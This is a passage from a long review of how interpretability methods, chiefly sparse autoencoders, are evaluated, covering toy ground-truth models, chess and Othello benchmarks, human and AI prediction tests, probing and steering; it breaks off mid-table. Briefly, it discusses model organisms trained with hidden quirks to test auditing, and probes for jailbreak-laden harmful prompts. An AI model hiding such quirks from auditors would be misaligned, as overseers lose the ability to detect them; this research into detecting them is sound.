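In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a known ground truth into a language model, a five-layer transformer trained on short children's stories. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active on each token keep their values. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the block's output, so the output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors, which is the kind of data an SAE assumes.

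They trained an SAE on the middle layer's MLP outputs with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, so a perfect solution was possible. For each true vector, they found the most similar direction in the SAE's dictionary. The average similarity was 0.465, compared with roughly 0.23 for random directions. A transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input, reached 0.709. The researchers suggest that the SAE can use any directions that make reconstruction easy, while the transcoder has to reproduce what the block does.

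The transcoder stayed well ahead when Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina changed how many features were active or how the methods selected them. With four active features, for example, it scored 0.661 and the SAE scored 0.378. This makes it less likely that the transcoder won because it has the same form as the block it was imitating. The SAE's low score is also hard to blame on the data, because these vectors and their firing rates came from training on text and were not invented.

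It is less certain that the neurons are the model's features. A judge using written descriptions predicted when they would fire with an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The researchers found a recognisable concept in each of 20 randomly chosen neurons, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. This is good evidence that most neurons have a meaning, but some could still combine several features or represent only part of one.

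The same team used the model to test whether polysemantic neurons are mixtures of simpler features. They trained an ordinary block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse block, which has 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller block drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, which often had unrelated meanings. So compression can produce the mixtures that SAEs try to undo, though this doesn't show that ordinary language models form them in the same way.

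### Supervised dictionaries

Another approach is to use an ordinary language model but restrict the task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research suggested that the model relies on the repeated name, the other name, and their order.

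Makelov and colleagues used these facts to build a dictionary with labels. To get the direction for "the repeated name is John", they averaged the activations for all the sentences where this was true and subtracted the average for all sentences. They could then approximate any activation as

activation ≈ overall average + u(repeated name) + u(other name) + u(order)

where each u is the direction for that fact's value. To change a fact, they subtracted the old direction and added the new one. They compared the result with what the model predicted when they replaced the whole activation with one from a sentence where the fact really was different. The predictions agreed more than 80% of the time, although for the repeated name they often agreed even without an edit.

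The dictionary is a weaker form of ground truth than a simulated feature. The names and their order are certain, but it is a hypothesis that GPT-2 represents them as three separate parts, though the successful edits support it. The dictionary does show that short, editable descriptions of these activations exist, so an SAE that can't provide one falls short of what is achievable.

Editing the features of SAEs trained on sentences from the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that should come last, but this required altering more features. With SAEs trained on general web text, a noticeable effect often required altering 32 or more. These SAEs did no better than task-trained SAEs whose dictionaries were fixed random directions. Makelov and colleagues say they didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly, so better ones may be possible.

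The SAEs looked better when the researchers tried to interpret them. Many features matched a name, a group of names or a name in a certain position, and keeping only the features with a clear match often preserved much of the model's performance. In the editing test, the researchers chose the best features for each sentence regardless of what they meant, so that SAEs wouldn't be penalised for dividing the task up differently. Even so, the test measured only whether SAEs could be used to change facts that people had chosen.

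The labelled directions also helped the researchers find out why SAEs missed some information. In one attention head, both names affected the model's answer about equally, but the SAEs learned many features for the non-repeated name and few for the repeated one. The directions for the non-repeated name were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs found more features for the repeated name. An SAE can therefore miss information that affects the model's answer because the same activation contains other information with slightly longer directions.

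### Models with a planted quirk

The most realistic tests use model organisms, which are full language models that researchers have trained to misbehave or to have a harmless quirk. An interpretability method passes if it helps an investigator who doesn't know the quirk discover it.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the result depends on how researchers plant the quirk. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to believe false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food, or to bring up submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Otherwise, a quirk might be easier to find just because it was stronger.

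The training method still made a large difference. One technique, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It was among the least successful techniques on models where the researchers had worked the quirk into the original training data instead of adding it afterwards. Those models are probably more realistic, since a natural quirk would come from ordinary training.

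Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 more models, each on the responses of a model that already had the quirk. The oracle's average accuracy was 16.3% for those that learned from the trained models and 41.1% for the trained models themselves. The ranking of training methods often changed with the quirk, the technique and the underlying language model, but training on the same data in a different order made little difference, so the variation isn't mainly due to chance.

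A high score on one model organism may reflect how its makers trained it more than how good the method is. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models trained in many different ways. They used small models with harmless quirks and don't know how the results would change for deception in a larger model. They also tried SAEs but got little valid signal from them, so the study provides more evidence about other techniques.

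Low scores are also difficult to interpret because researchers know what behaviour they planted but not how the model represents it. Szablewski and colleagues applied the oracle to text unrelated to the quirk. A model that mentions submarines only in military discussions may not represent submarines while processing text on another topic, in which case the oracle would have nothing to detect.

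## Does recovering a known structure show that people can understand the model?

Suppose an SAE trained on a chess model had a coverage of 1, so that it had a perfect detector for every fact on the researchers' list. It would be tempting to conclude that people could now understand the model. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The facts on the list are the concepts the model works with.
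2. The model uses the features that detect those facts.
3. A feature that matches a fact explains something to a person.
4. A person who understands the features understands the computation.

A high score is some evidence for the first assumption but very little for the others.

### Are the listed facts the model's own concepts?

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions, since they chose the facts on the list themselves.

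One of their features seems to detect the opponent's knight on e7 or e2, depending on whose turn it is. A list of facts organised by colour and square would split this into two facts, and the feature's score can depend heavily on which wording is used. Suppose Black has a knight on e7 in 10% of positions and White has one on e2 in another 10%, whoever is to move. In 1,000 positions, half with each player to move, the feature fires 50 times for the black knight and 50 times for the white one. If it is scored as a detector of "black knight on e7", it is right 50 of the 100 times it fires and catches 50 of the 100 true cases. Its F1 is therefore 0.50, compared with 1 if it is scored as a detector of the opponent's knight.

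Scoring only White's turns avoids this problem, but Karvonen and colleagues knew to do so because earlier research had found the "mine" and "yours" coding. Researchers can't correct the list this way for a concept that nobody has worked out yet. Such concepts probably exist, and a list based on chess textbooks would leave them out. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero that appeared to be new when the researchers compared its games with human ones.

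This objection is a better explanation for a low score than a reason to dismiss a high one. Researchers don't use the list to train the SAE, so if it learned an accurate feature for every fact, their expectations could hardly be the only reason. Human concepts are also a reasonable place to start. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. Still, a perfect score would show only that the model represents the listed facts, not how many other concepts it has or whether they matter more.

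### Does the model use what its features detect?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify claims about a model's internals using a three-level ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level covers associations, such as whether a feature fires when a fact is true. The middle level covers interventions, such as whether changing the feature changes the output. The top level covers counterfactuals, such as whether this particular output would have been different if the feature had been different. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher level.

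For example, a probe might predict from a layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request. But those activations might not cause the refusal, because something in an earlier layer could affect both.

Coverage is evidence at the lowest level. Joshi and colleagues put the claim that a feature "represents" a concept at the top level, so making that claim from coverage alone skips two steps.

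To find out how common such gaps are, they examined 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the 185 they could score, 53.5% used language that readers could take to mean more than the method supports. Most of these gaps were one level. Typically, researchers had changed some activations and then described "the circuit" for a behaviour, which suggests there is only one. The gap was two levels for 12.4% of the claims.

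These figures are rough. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original labelling, and when seven AI models classified the same claims, they agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scoring also counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can read the information. Excluding claims whose gap comes only from conventional wording lowers the share to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

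Board games provide evidence at the middle level, because editing the directions that represent the board in Othello-GPT and chess-GPT changed the models' moves. Researchers found those directions with labelled probes, so the edits show that the models use information about the board, but testing whether they use a particular SAE feature would require changing that feature.

Kutasov and Steinberg did this in a five-day student project, *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*. They studied 30 features that Karvonen and colleagues' scoring had identified as perfect classifiers of whether the player to move is in check. When they set all 30 to 30% of their maximum strength, the model became much more likely to start its move with "K", for king, whether or not the player was in check, so the features can affect the move. But the edit also raised the scores of many characters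 that can't come next in the transcript. About half of the SAE's features specialise in one part of the notation, so Kutasov and Steinberg believe that many of the 30 have no effect on the prediction at the full stops, where Karvonen and colleagues scored them.

Kutasov and Steinberg also tested whether the features only track the plus sign in the notation, by deleting the sign but keeping the moves the same. The 30 features almost never fired, and the share of legal moves fell from about 100% to about 60%. They argue that a model with no information about the check would have done even worse, so the model must have some information about check that these features don't capture. The model can also detect check before the sign appears, since it predicted the sign about 97% of the time when they cut off transcripts just before it.

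The 60% may understate how well the model can detect check from the moves. In its training data, a move that gave check normally had a plus sign, so a missing sign is evidence that the king is safe. The model may have combined this misleading evidence with what it computed from the moves. Either way, the features that scored perfectly for "in check" depended on the plus sign.

### Is a matching feature an explanation?

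Coverage doesn't measure how hard it is to work out what a feature means. It starts from a labelled fact, but somebody trying to understand an unfamiliar model has to start with the feature.

For the check features, Kutasov and Steinberg listed simple descriptions, such as which piece was attacking the king and from what direction, and kept those that applied to most of the positions where a feature fired strongly. One feature fired for checks from a knight, another for checks from a rook or queen to the side of the king, and two more for checks from a rook or queen above it. Many features had no intuitive description, and almost all of the rest had a few unexplained exceptions. Someone who knew only the label "in check" couldn't tell these features apart, because it was true of all of them.

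An ordinary test of the label might not reveal the problem. Suppose 5% of positions are checks, and a researcher tests the label "in check" on 20 positions where the knight feature fires and 20 random ones. The label correctly predicts that the feature will fire on the first 20 and that it won't fire on roughly 19 of the random ones, because they aren't checks. The label scores about 39 out of 40, even though it is wrong about every check from any other piece. Kutasov and Steinberg raise a similar concern in reply to a reader who suggested using a language model to label the features.

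Researchers also give many features of ordinary language models the same description. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The experts gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". Some sharing is expected because the features came from several layers of two models, and many layers may carry information about plurals. But the label doesn't distinguish these features from one another.

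*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's research on SAEs more broadly. It argues that Anthropic acknowledges a sharp distinction between learned features and human concepts, but relies on the two matching when it uses features to explain a model.

People can sometimes work out what a feature does without being given the answer. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents a tool for exploring SAE features and a study with 12 computer science students. In one example, a user interested in superheroes found a promising feature on the tool's map. Testing showed the user that the first guess was wrong, because the feature fired for entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not for traditional heroes such as Hercules.

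People and AI judges also seem to interpret features similarly. In *C²R* (2026), three people predicted when 30 SAE features would fire, making 450 predictions each, and an AI judge gave the same answer 97.3% of the time. This supports using the AI judge in place of people, but it measures agreement, not accuracy. If a feature rarely fires, two judges can agree on most passages just by answering "no".

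A feature that matches a known structure is a good candidate for an explanation, especially in chess, where any player understands "a knight on f3". But researchers need to test the label on inputs that separate it from other plausible labels. For example, a feature labeled "in check" might instead respond to the plus sign that marks check in the transcript. Both labels make the same predictions on ordinary transcripts, but researchers can distinguish them by deleting the plus sign.

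### Do the parts add up to the computation?

If the model uses every feature and all the labels are right, someone who reads the features will know where each piece stands, which they could also learn by replaying the moves. They still won't know how the model gets from the moves to the board, or from the board to its next move. Singh and colleagues found local rules that partly explain this for Othello-GPT, but they found them by studying neurons and their effects, not by matching features to squares.

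Barez and colleagues describe a further difficulty, which they call the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so researchers who study an approximation of a model, such as an SAE, may find features or circuits that don't exist in the original and miss some that do. The original model could therefore have a circuit for deception even if they find none in the approximation.

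As one solution, Barez and colleagues suggest copying internal values from one run to another in both networks and checking whether the changes have matching effects. Researchers could also train the approximation to pass this test. Passing would be much stronger evidence than accurate reconstruction, though only for the changes tested.

A circuit can also reproduce a model's correct answers without explaining its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that the hand-built circuits it tested, and most of those found automatically, accounted poorly for the model's errors. A circuit that answers correctly where the model answers wrongly may describe a good way to do the task, but it leaves out whatever caused the mistake. Similarly, knowing the board that the probe read from Balogh and Jelasity's chess models would not have explained most of the models' illegal moves.

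A network may not have one true description. Barez and colleagues note that calling a component a "previous-token copier" involves a human choice, and that researchers can describe the same circuit at different levels, such as how attention moves information or how its matrices break down into simpler ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that SAE features are only one way to divide up a model's activity, so they do not determine its mechanism.

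Two descriptions of a system at different levels can both be true. A conventional chess program, for example, can be described in terms of piece values and search or in terms of machine instructions. An incomplete description can also be useful. Someone who knew that chess-GPT relies on plus signs would understand little of its computation, but could predict one of its failures. That suggests measuring understanding by what people can do with an explanation.

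### Testing understanding directly

A survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, assesses whether features are meaningful, whether they are faithful to the model's mechanism and whether they are useful as separate questions. None of these is quite the same as whether a person understands the model better. For that, Barez and colleagues propose not only their prediction test but also asking people to identify the cause of an error or suggest a repair. They score repairs as

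debugging utility = P(error fixed with the explanation) − P(error fixed without it)

If 20 of 40 people fix an error with the explanation and 12 of another 40 fix it without, the score is 0.50 − 0.30, or 0.20. The group without the explanation is needed because people can often work out a lot from the model's outputs alone. Expertise also affects the result, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a doctor.

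Many studies with human participants collect opinions instead. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a system that makes mechanistic analyses accessible to a wider audience, but acknowledges that its user study collected only subjective ratings. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people rated how plausible descriptions of SAE features were, and their ratings were within one point of each other for 92.5% of the features. Two people can both find a description plausible even when it is wrong about what the model does.

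Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did test prediction. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer, and a related follow-up question. Participants predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without an explanation and then with one that GPT-4 had written. The study used 50 starting questions with seven follow-ups each.

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each condition, that is about 14 more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. When the follow-up reversed an assumption in the original question, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, which is still worse than random guessing. The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up.

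These explanations came from the model's own account of its reasoning, not from its activations. A closer comparison is with concept bottleneck models, which predict from named concepts that people can change. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), nearly 75% of the changes that non-experts made to accurate models involved switching concepts on or off to see what happened, and their recall of the concepts eventually improved. The researchers conclude that participants used the concepts to understand the model. Experts in a separate study made fewer changes over time, perhaps because they had learned how the model behaved, but they also reported giving its predictions little weight.

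*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* reports the most direct chess test, which involved four of the world's top grandmasters. The researchers first checked that another AI system could learn each concept they had extracted from AlphaZero. They then gave the grandmasters example positions and some of the lines AlphaZero had considered. All four did better afterwards than at the start. The sample is very small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. But the experiment tested whether people could apply what they had learned from a model, which coverage cannot measure.

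### Can AI systems stand in for people?

To avoid the cost of human studies, many researchers ask a language model to make the predictions, with mixed results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), seeing a small model's explanation of its own answer raised an AI predictor's accuracy from 65.7% to 69.5%. For a slightly larger model, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 71.5%. Those gains are about 11% and 16% of the largest possible improvement. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) found that explanations helped with predicting news summaries, but that there was much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. On an earlier benchmark, *ALMANACS* (2023), none of the interpretability methods tested consistently improved predictions.

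*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the test most relevant to SAEs. Karvonen also led the work on coverage. An AI agent looked for surprising behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function called `randomNum` in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30.

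The researchers then gave a second agent the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some trials, the agent could also inspect the active SAE features, each with a written description, at up to 32 places in the text at a time. Neither this nor two other tools for reading activations improved its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

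The tools sometimes helped, but at other times they missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Their outputs usually covered both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. A list of accurate feature descriptions can therefore leave out the relationship that a person most needs to know.

The test has limits. The agent could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. Nobody knows how well the agent would have done with a perfect explanation, and people might use the same descriptions differently than the agent did. Similar tools have also helped agents discover quirks that researchers had trained into a model, but these quirks are easier to spot because they often show up as concepts unrelated to the prompt.

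AI predictors can also produce misleading scores. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new examples. The classifier had labelled half the examples correctly and half incorrectly, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several data sets, the predictors scored above 0.7 without being given any explanation of the classifier. They were probably solving the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

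Good explanations could then help only a little. When the classifier had to tell dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while an SAE gave "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both methods scored 0.712. Explanations made a clearer difference on a harder task, which involved telling apart easily confused emotions.

Hiding the class names created another problem. If the predictor must choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1", an explanation can help simply by revealing that Class 0 means "surgeon". Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that did only this, and it beat every other concept-based method. They recommend including it as a baseline and using more examples that the classifier gets wrong.

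### When persuasion beats faithfulness

Scores based on ratings have a different weakness, because people may prefer an explanation for its style. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants compared explanations written by a language model with explanations that highlighted words in the text. They strongly preferred the written ones, with average ratings for satisfaction and understandability more than one standard deviation above neutral. But in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting explanations in more fluent language did not reliably help an AI judge predict a model's answers. A developer who optimised for ratings could therefore produce explanations that people like more without learning more from them.

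Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident but barely more accurate. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that didn't determine the model's answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Some of the extra confidence may also have come from seeing the question a second time.

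Training models to explain themselves doesn't necessarily solve this. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models on explanations from their investigations, then tested whether the models' new explanations helped other AI systems make predictions. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Prediction tests guard against plausible but false explanations better than ratings do, provided that they include inputs where a plausible story and the true cause lead to different answers. Even then, a false explanation can lead to good predictions on every input the researchers try, so testing what people can do with an explanation doesn't replace interventions that check whether it is faithful.

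### What a low coverage score can establish

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, as long as the fact is present in the activations in the form that the researchers listed. For example, linear probes easily read "the player to move can give check" from the chess model, but the SAEs provided neither one good detector for it nor a set of reliable partial ones. Developers can use a failure like this to reject or improve a method without first agreeing on what it means to understand a model.

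## Do good scores on games and simulations carry over to ordinary language models?

A developer who rejects an SAE because of its chess scores is assuming that it would also do badly on ordinary text. This is a question of external validity, or how far a result holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. Karvonen and colleagues note that their scores apply only to chess and Othello, and they consider it a significant challenge to build comparable ones for natural language. They also did not test whether anyone could use the features.

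### What changes between a chessboard and a paragraph

In chess, a coverage score is an average over 768 piece-and-square facts, which together describe the whole board. Text has no such complete list, so a researcher has to choose which concepts to score an SAE on, and the average would depend on whether they chose, for example, 100 concepts from sport or 100 from law.

The number of features in the SAE may matter too. The chess SAEs had at least 4,096 features for those 768 facts, although the model also represents other things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that when an SAE has fewer features than its language model, training encourages it to mix several into one. They estimate that the directions in their simulation overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. A design that works well in chess might never have been tested with too few features.

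Chess facts, such as whether a knight is on f3, are also easier to define precisely than "harmful intent". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used prompts that ask how many words are in a harmful request. These prompts are harmless, even though they contain all the alarming words of the original request.

Labels for concepts like these contain mistakes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to relabel 1,000 sentences from a well-known grammar data set, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels. Human judges in an earlier study disagreed with 13%. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a feature that detects bad grammar perfectly will be only 75% accurate when measured against them.

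Most of these differences make chess an easier test than text, so success on chess is weak evidence of success on text. Failure is more worrying, unless something peculiar to the game causes it. For example, Othello's long lines of same-coloured discs may push an SAE towards one feature per line in a way that ordinary text does not.

### Five familiar patterns

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that results on SynthSAEBench, their simulation, do transfer to language models. Their evidence is that the simulation reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen there:

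- Matryoshka SAEs find good features despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but find poor features.
- Probes trained with labels detect concepts better than SAE features do.
- SAEs with a higher L0 have better recall and worse precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.

Some of these results would probably appear in almost any simulation. A method that learns from labels should beat one that doesn't, and detectors that fire more often will usually catch more true cases and raise more false alarms. The Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit results are better evidence, because in a less realistic simulation the designs with the best reconstruction could easily have learned the best features too.

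But the researchers knew all five patterns when they built the simulation, and they had to choose its settings without knowing the right values for a real model. There is no sign that they adjusted the settings to get the patterns, but in one case the settings did change how the designs ranked. When the researchers made the strength of each feature vary more from one input to the next, standard SAEs had the best MCC of any design.

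Results can also differ from one simulation to another. In one of the simulations by Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK recovered almost no features, but the best-performing design on SynthSAEBench is a variant of BatchTopK. At most one of these simulations can be a good guide to how BatchTopK will perform on a language model.

A prediction made in advance would be much stronger evidence than five known patterns. If a new design did well on SynthSAEBench before anyone had tried it on a language model, and then did well on language models too, it would be hard to attribute the agreement to how the researchers built the simulation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend working in roughly that order, running quick experiments in the simulation and then checking the promising ones on language models.

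### Did the winners on board games keep their lead?

On the board games, SAEs trained with p-annealing and gated SAEs had similar coverage, and both beat SAEs trained the standard way. Only p-annealing offers a real test of whether that advantage carries over to language models, because *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* had already reported that gated SAEs beat the prevailing methods there.

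In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared p-annealing and gated SAEs with newer designs on language models. In one comparison of SAEs with an L0 below 100, the order from best to worst was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and standard. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most designs performed about equally well, but p-annealing and standard SAEs lagged behind. So p-annealing still beat standard training, at least at low L0, but it no longer matched gated SAEs, and newer designs beat both. P-annealing's lead over standard training is only slight evidence that game scores predict results on text, because a random guess would have predicted it half the time.

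The detailed results match somewhat better between games and language models. Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered than p-annealed SAEs in both chess and language models. P-annealed SAEs consistently did better on absorption. Absorption lowers a feature's recall, so a design that avoids it should do relatively well on coverage.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for a practical benefit by using eight SAE designs, including both of these, to build classifiers for a wide range of concepts. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Chanin also found with SAEBench that small differences between designs are hard to separate from noise.

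### Detecting concepts

In their main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with training classifiers on a model's activations, which people already do without SAEs. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them should learn from fewer examples and pick up fewer irrelevant patterns than a linear probe trained on the full activation.

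They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, and recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. They compared the SAE probe, a sparse probe on 16 or 128 features, with logistic regression on the raw activation and four other standard classifiers.

The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who trains every available classifier, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses only that one on the test data. Simply counting how often the SAE probe came first on the test data would have been misleading, because any extra method will sometimes win by luck. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes would have slightly lowered the average test score.

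SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement under harder conditions, when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, or flipped up to half of the training labels. When the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, ordinary logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes.

One feature seemed to detect mentions of living rooms. Its ROC-AUC was nearly perfect on English sentences, at 0.99, but fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the feature did not fire on the French phrase.

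An earlier study by other researchers found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues think this may be because the probes were compared with weak baselines. When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of data sets. They won on 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, and on 8.7% when the baseline probe could also use the whole text.

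Smith and colleagues tested one safety-relevant task, recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. A linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fully separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training set. Probes on about 20 features could separate the training prompts, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap.

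The SAE had also lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on its reconstructions had a lower AUROC than one trained on the original activations, by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A test using only familiar prompts would barely have detected the loss.

Neither study shows that the features are wrong. Smith and colleagues doubt that even a perfect SAE would have done better, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts the model uses. Kantamneni and colleagues also say that a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They suggest repeating the experiment on board-game models, where researchers know many of the features. If probes built on those known features also failed to beat ordinary probes, probing would be a poor test of SAEs.

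SAEs did help find faults in data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before comparing SAEs with a linear probe. The correction presumably helped the probe too, so the comparison may understate the value of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar faults and then showed that ordinary classifiers could reveal them too, although a fault is easier to find with a second method when you already know it is there.

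The DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority after these results. They say that their own experiment would not have justified the change on its own, but that other teams had found similar failures in probing, steering and unlearning, and that the few clear successes were in rather niche settings. They still expect SAEs to be useful in some situations.

Labelled probes far outscored SAEs on chess coverage well before the studies on language models also found probes ahead. This is the clearest case of a game result that carried over, although a method with labels was always likely to do better than one without. Smith and colleagues were surprised, however, that the linear probe kept its lead on unfamiliar prompts.

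### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering, such as trying to make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the user asks. It used 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. The concepts came from the written descriptions of SAE features, so in principle the SAE had a feature for every one.

A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a response with a 0 on any of them scores 0. The researchers also tested how well each method could detect the concept in a text.

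| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Further training (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

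LoRA trains a small set of additional weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction for both tasks. The difference in means is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. It beat the SAE on both tasks, but asking for the concept in the prompt steered far better than either method.

Wu and colleagues partly blame the feature descriptions, which another language model had written. The descriptions explain much of the poor detection, since the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature for each concept. Steering did not improve, so better detection doesn't guarantee better control. The linear probe shows this even more clearly, since it was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the SAE.

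Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, have since reported somewhat more favorable results for SAEs. They labelled features using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity matched the tag at several thresholds, using an F1 score adjusted for how common the tag is. Coverage similarly compares features with facts about a board. They then dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

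Steering with features from several of the sites worked about as well as LoRA, which had scored around 0.6 on the same model, but not as well as prompting. Choosing features just by when they fired, without checking their effects on the output, made the results only modestly worse. This is encouraging for scores like coverage, because a close match with a human label was a fair guide to what a feature does.

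These results aren't directly comparable with AxBench's, however. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and tested whether the SAE could steer towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for concepts that the SAE had captured well, which may not include the one a user wants. They also used simpler labels, which raised the scores for prompting too. They list tuning each feature's strength as another difference, but Wu and colleagues also report tuning it separately for every concept.

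The AI judge's scoring is imperfect. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave a topic score of 0 to several responses that clearly matched the intended topic.

### Claims that can fail

All these tests measure interpretability by what it lets people do. A blog post about the probing experiments, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, argues that it isn't clear whether research is making progress unless it measurably improves performance on a useful real-world task. Smith and colleagues looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, so that any method could compete.

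In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers' claims about a model should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some experiment could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism and small changes to the input don't overturn it. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do under untested conditions.

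Their main example is a translation model that gives "doctor" a masculine form in Spanish. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron controls the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or men, which would not. Both explanations fit the training data perfectly, but they make different predictions about a female doctor, so testing the model on a sentence about one can show which is right.

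The claim that chess-GPT's check features depend on the plus sign meets the first of these standards, because Kutasov and Steinberg tested it by deleting the sign, which could have proved it wrong. The claim that a feature represents check is harder to refute until someone says what should happen when the sign is missing.

Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods, and none of them meets all three standards.

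| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
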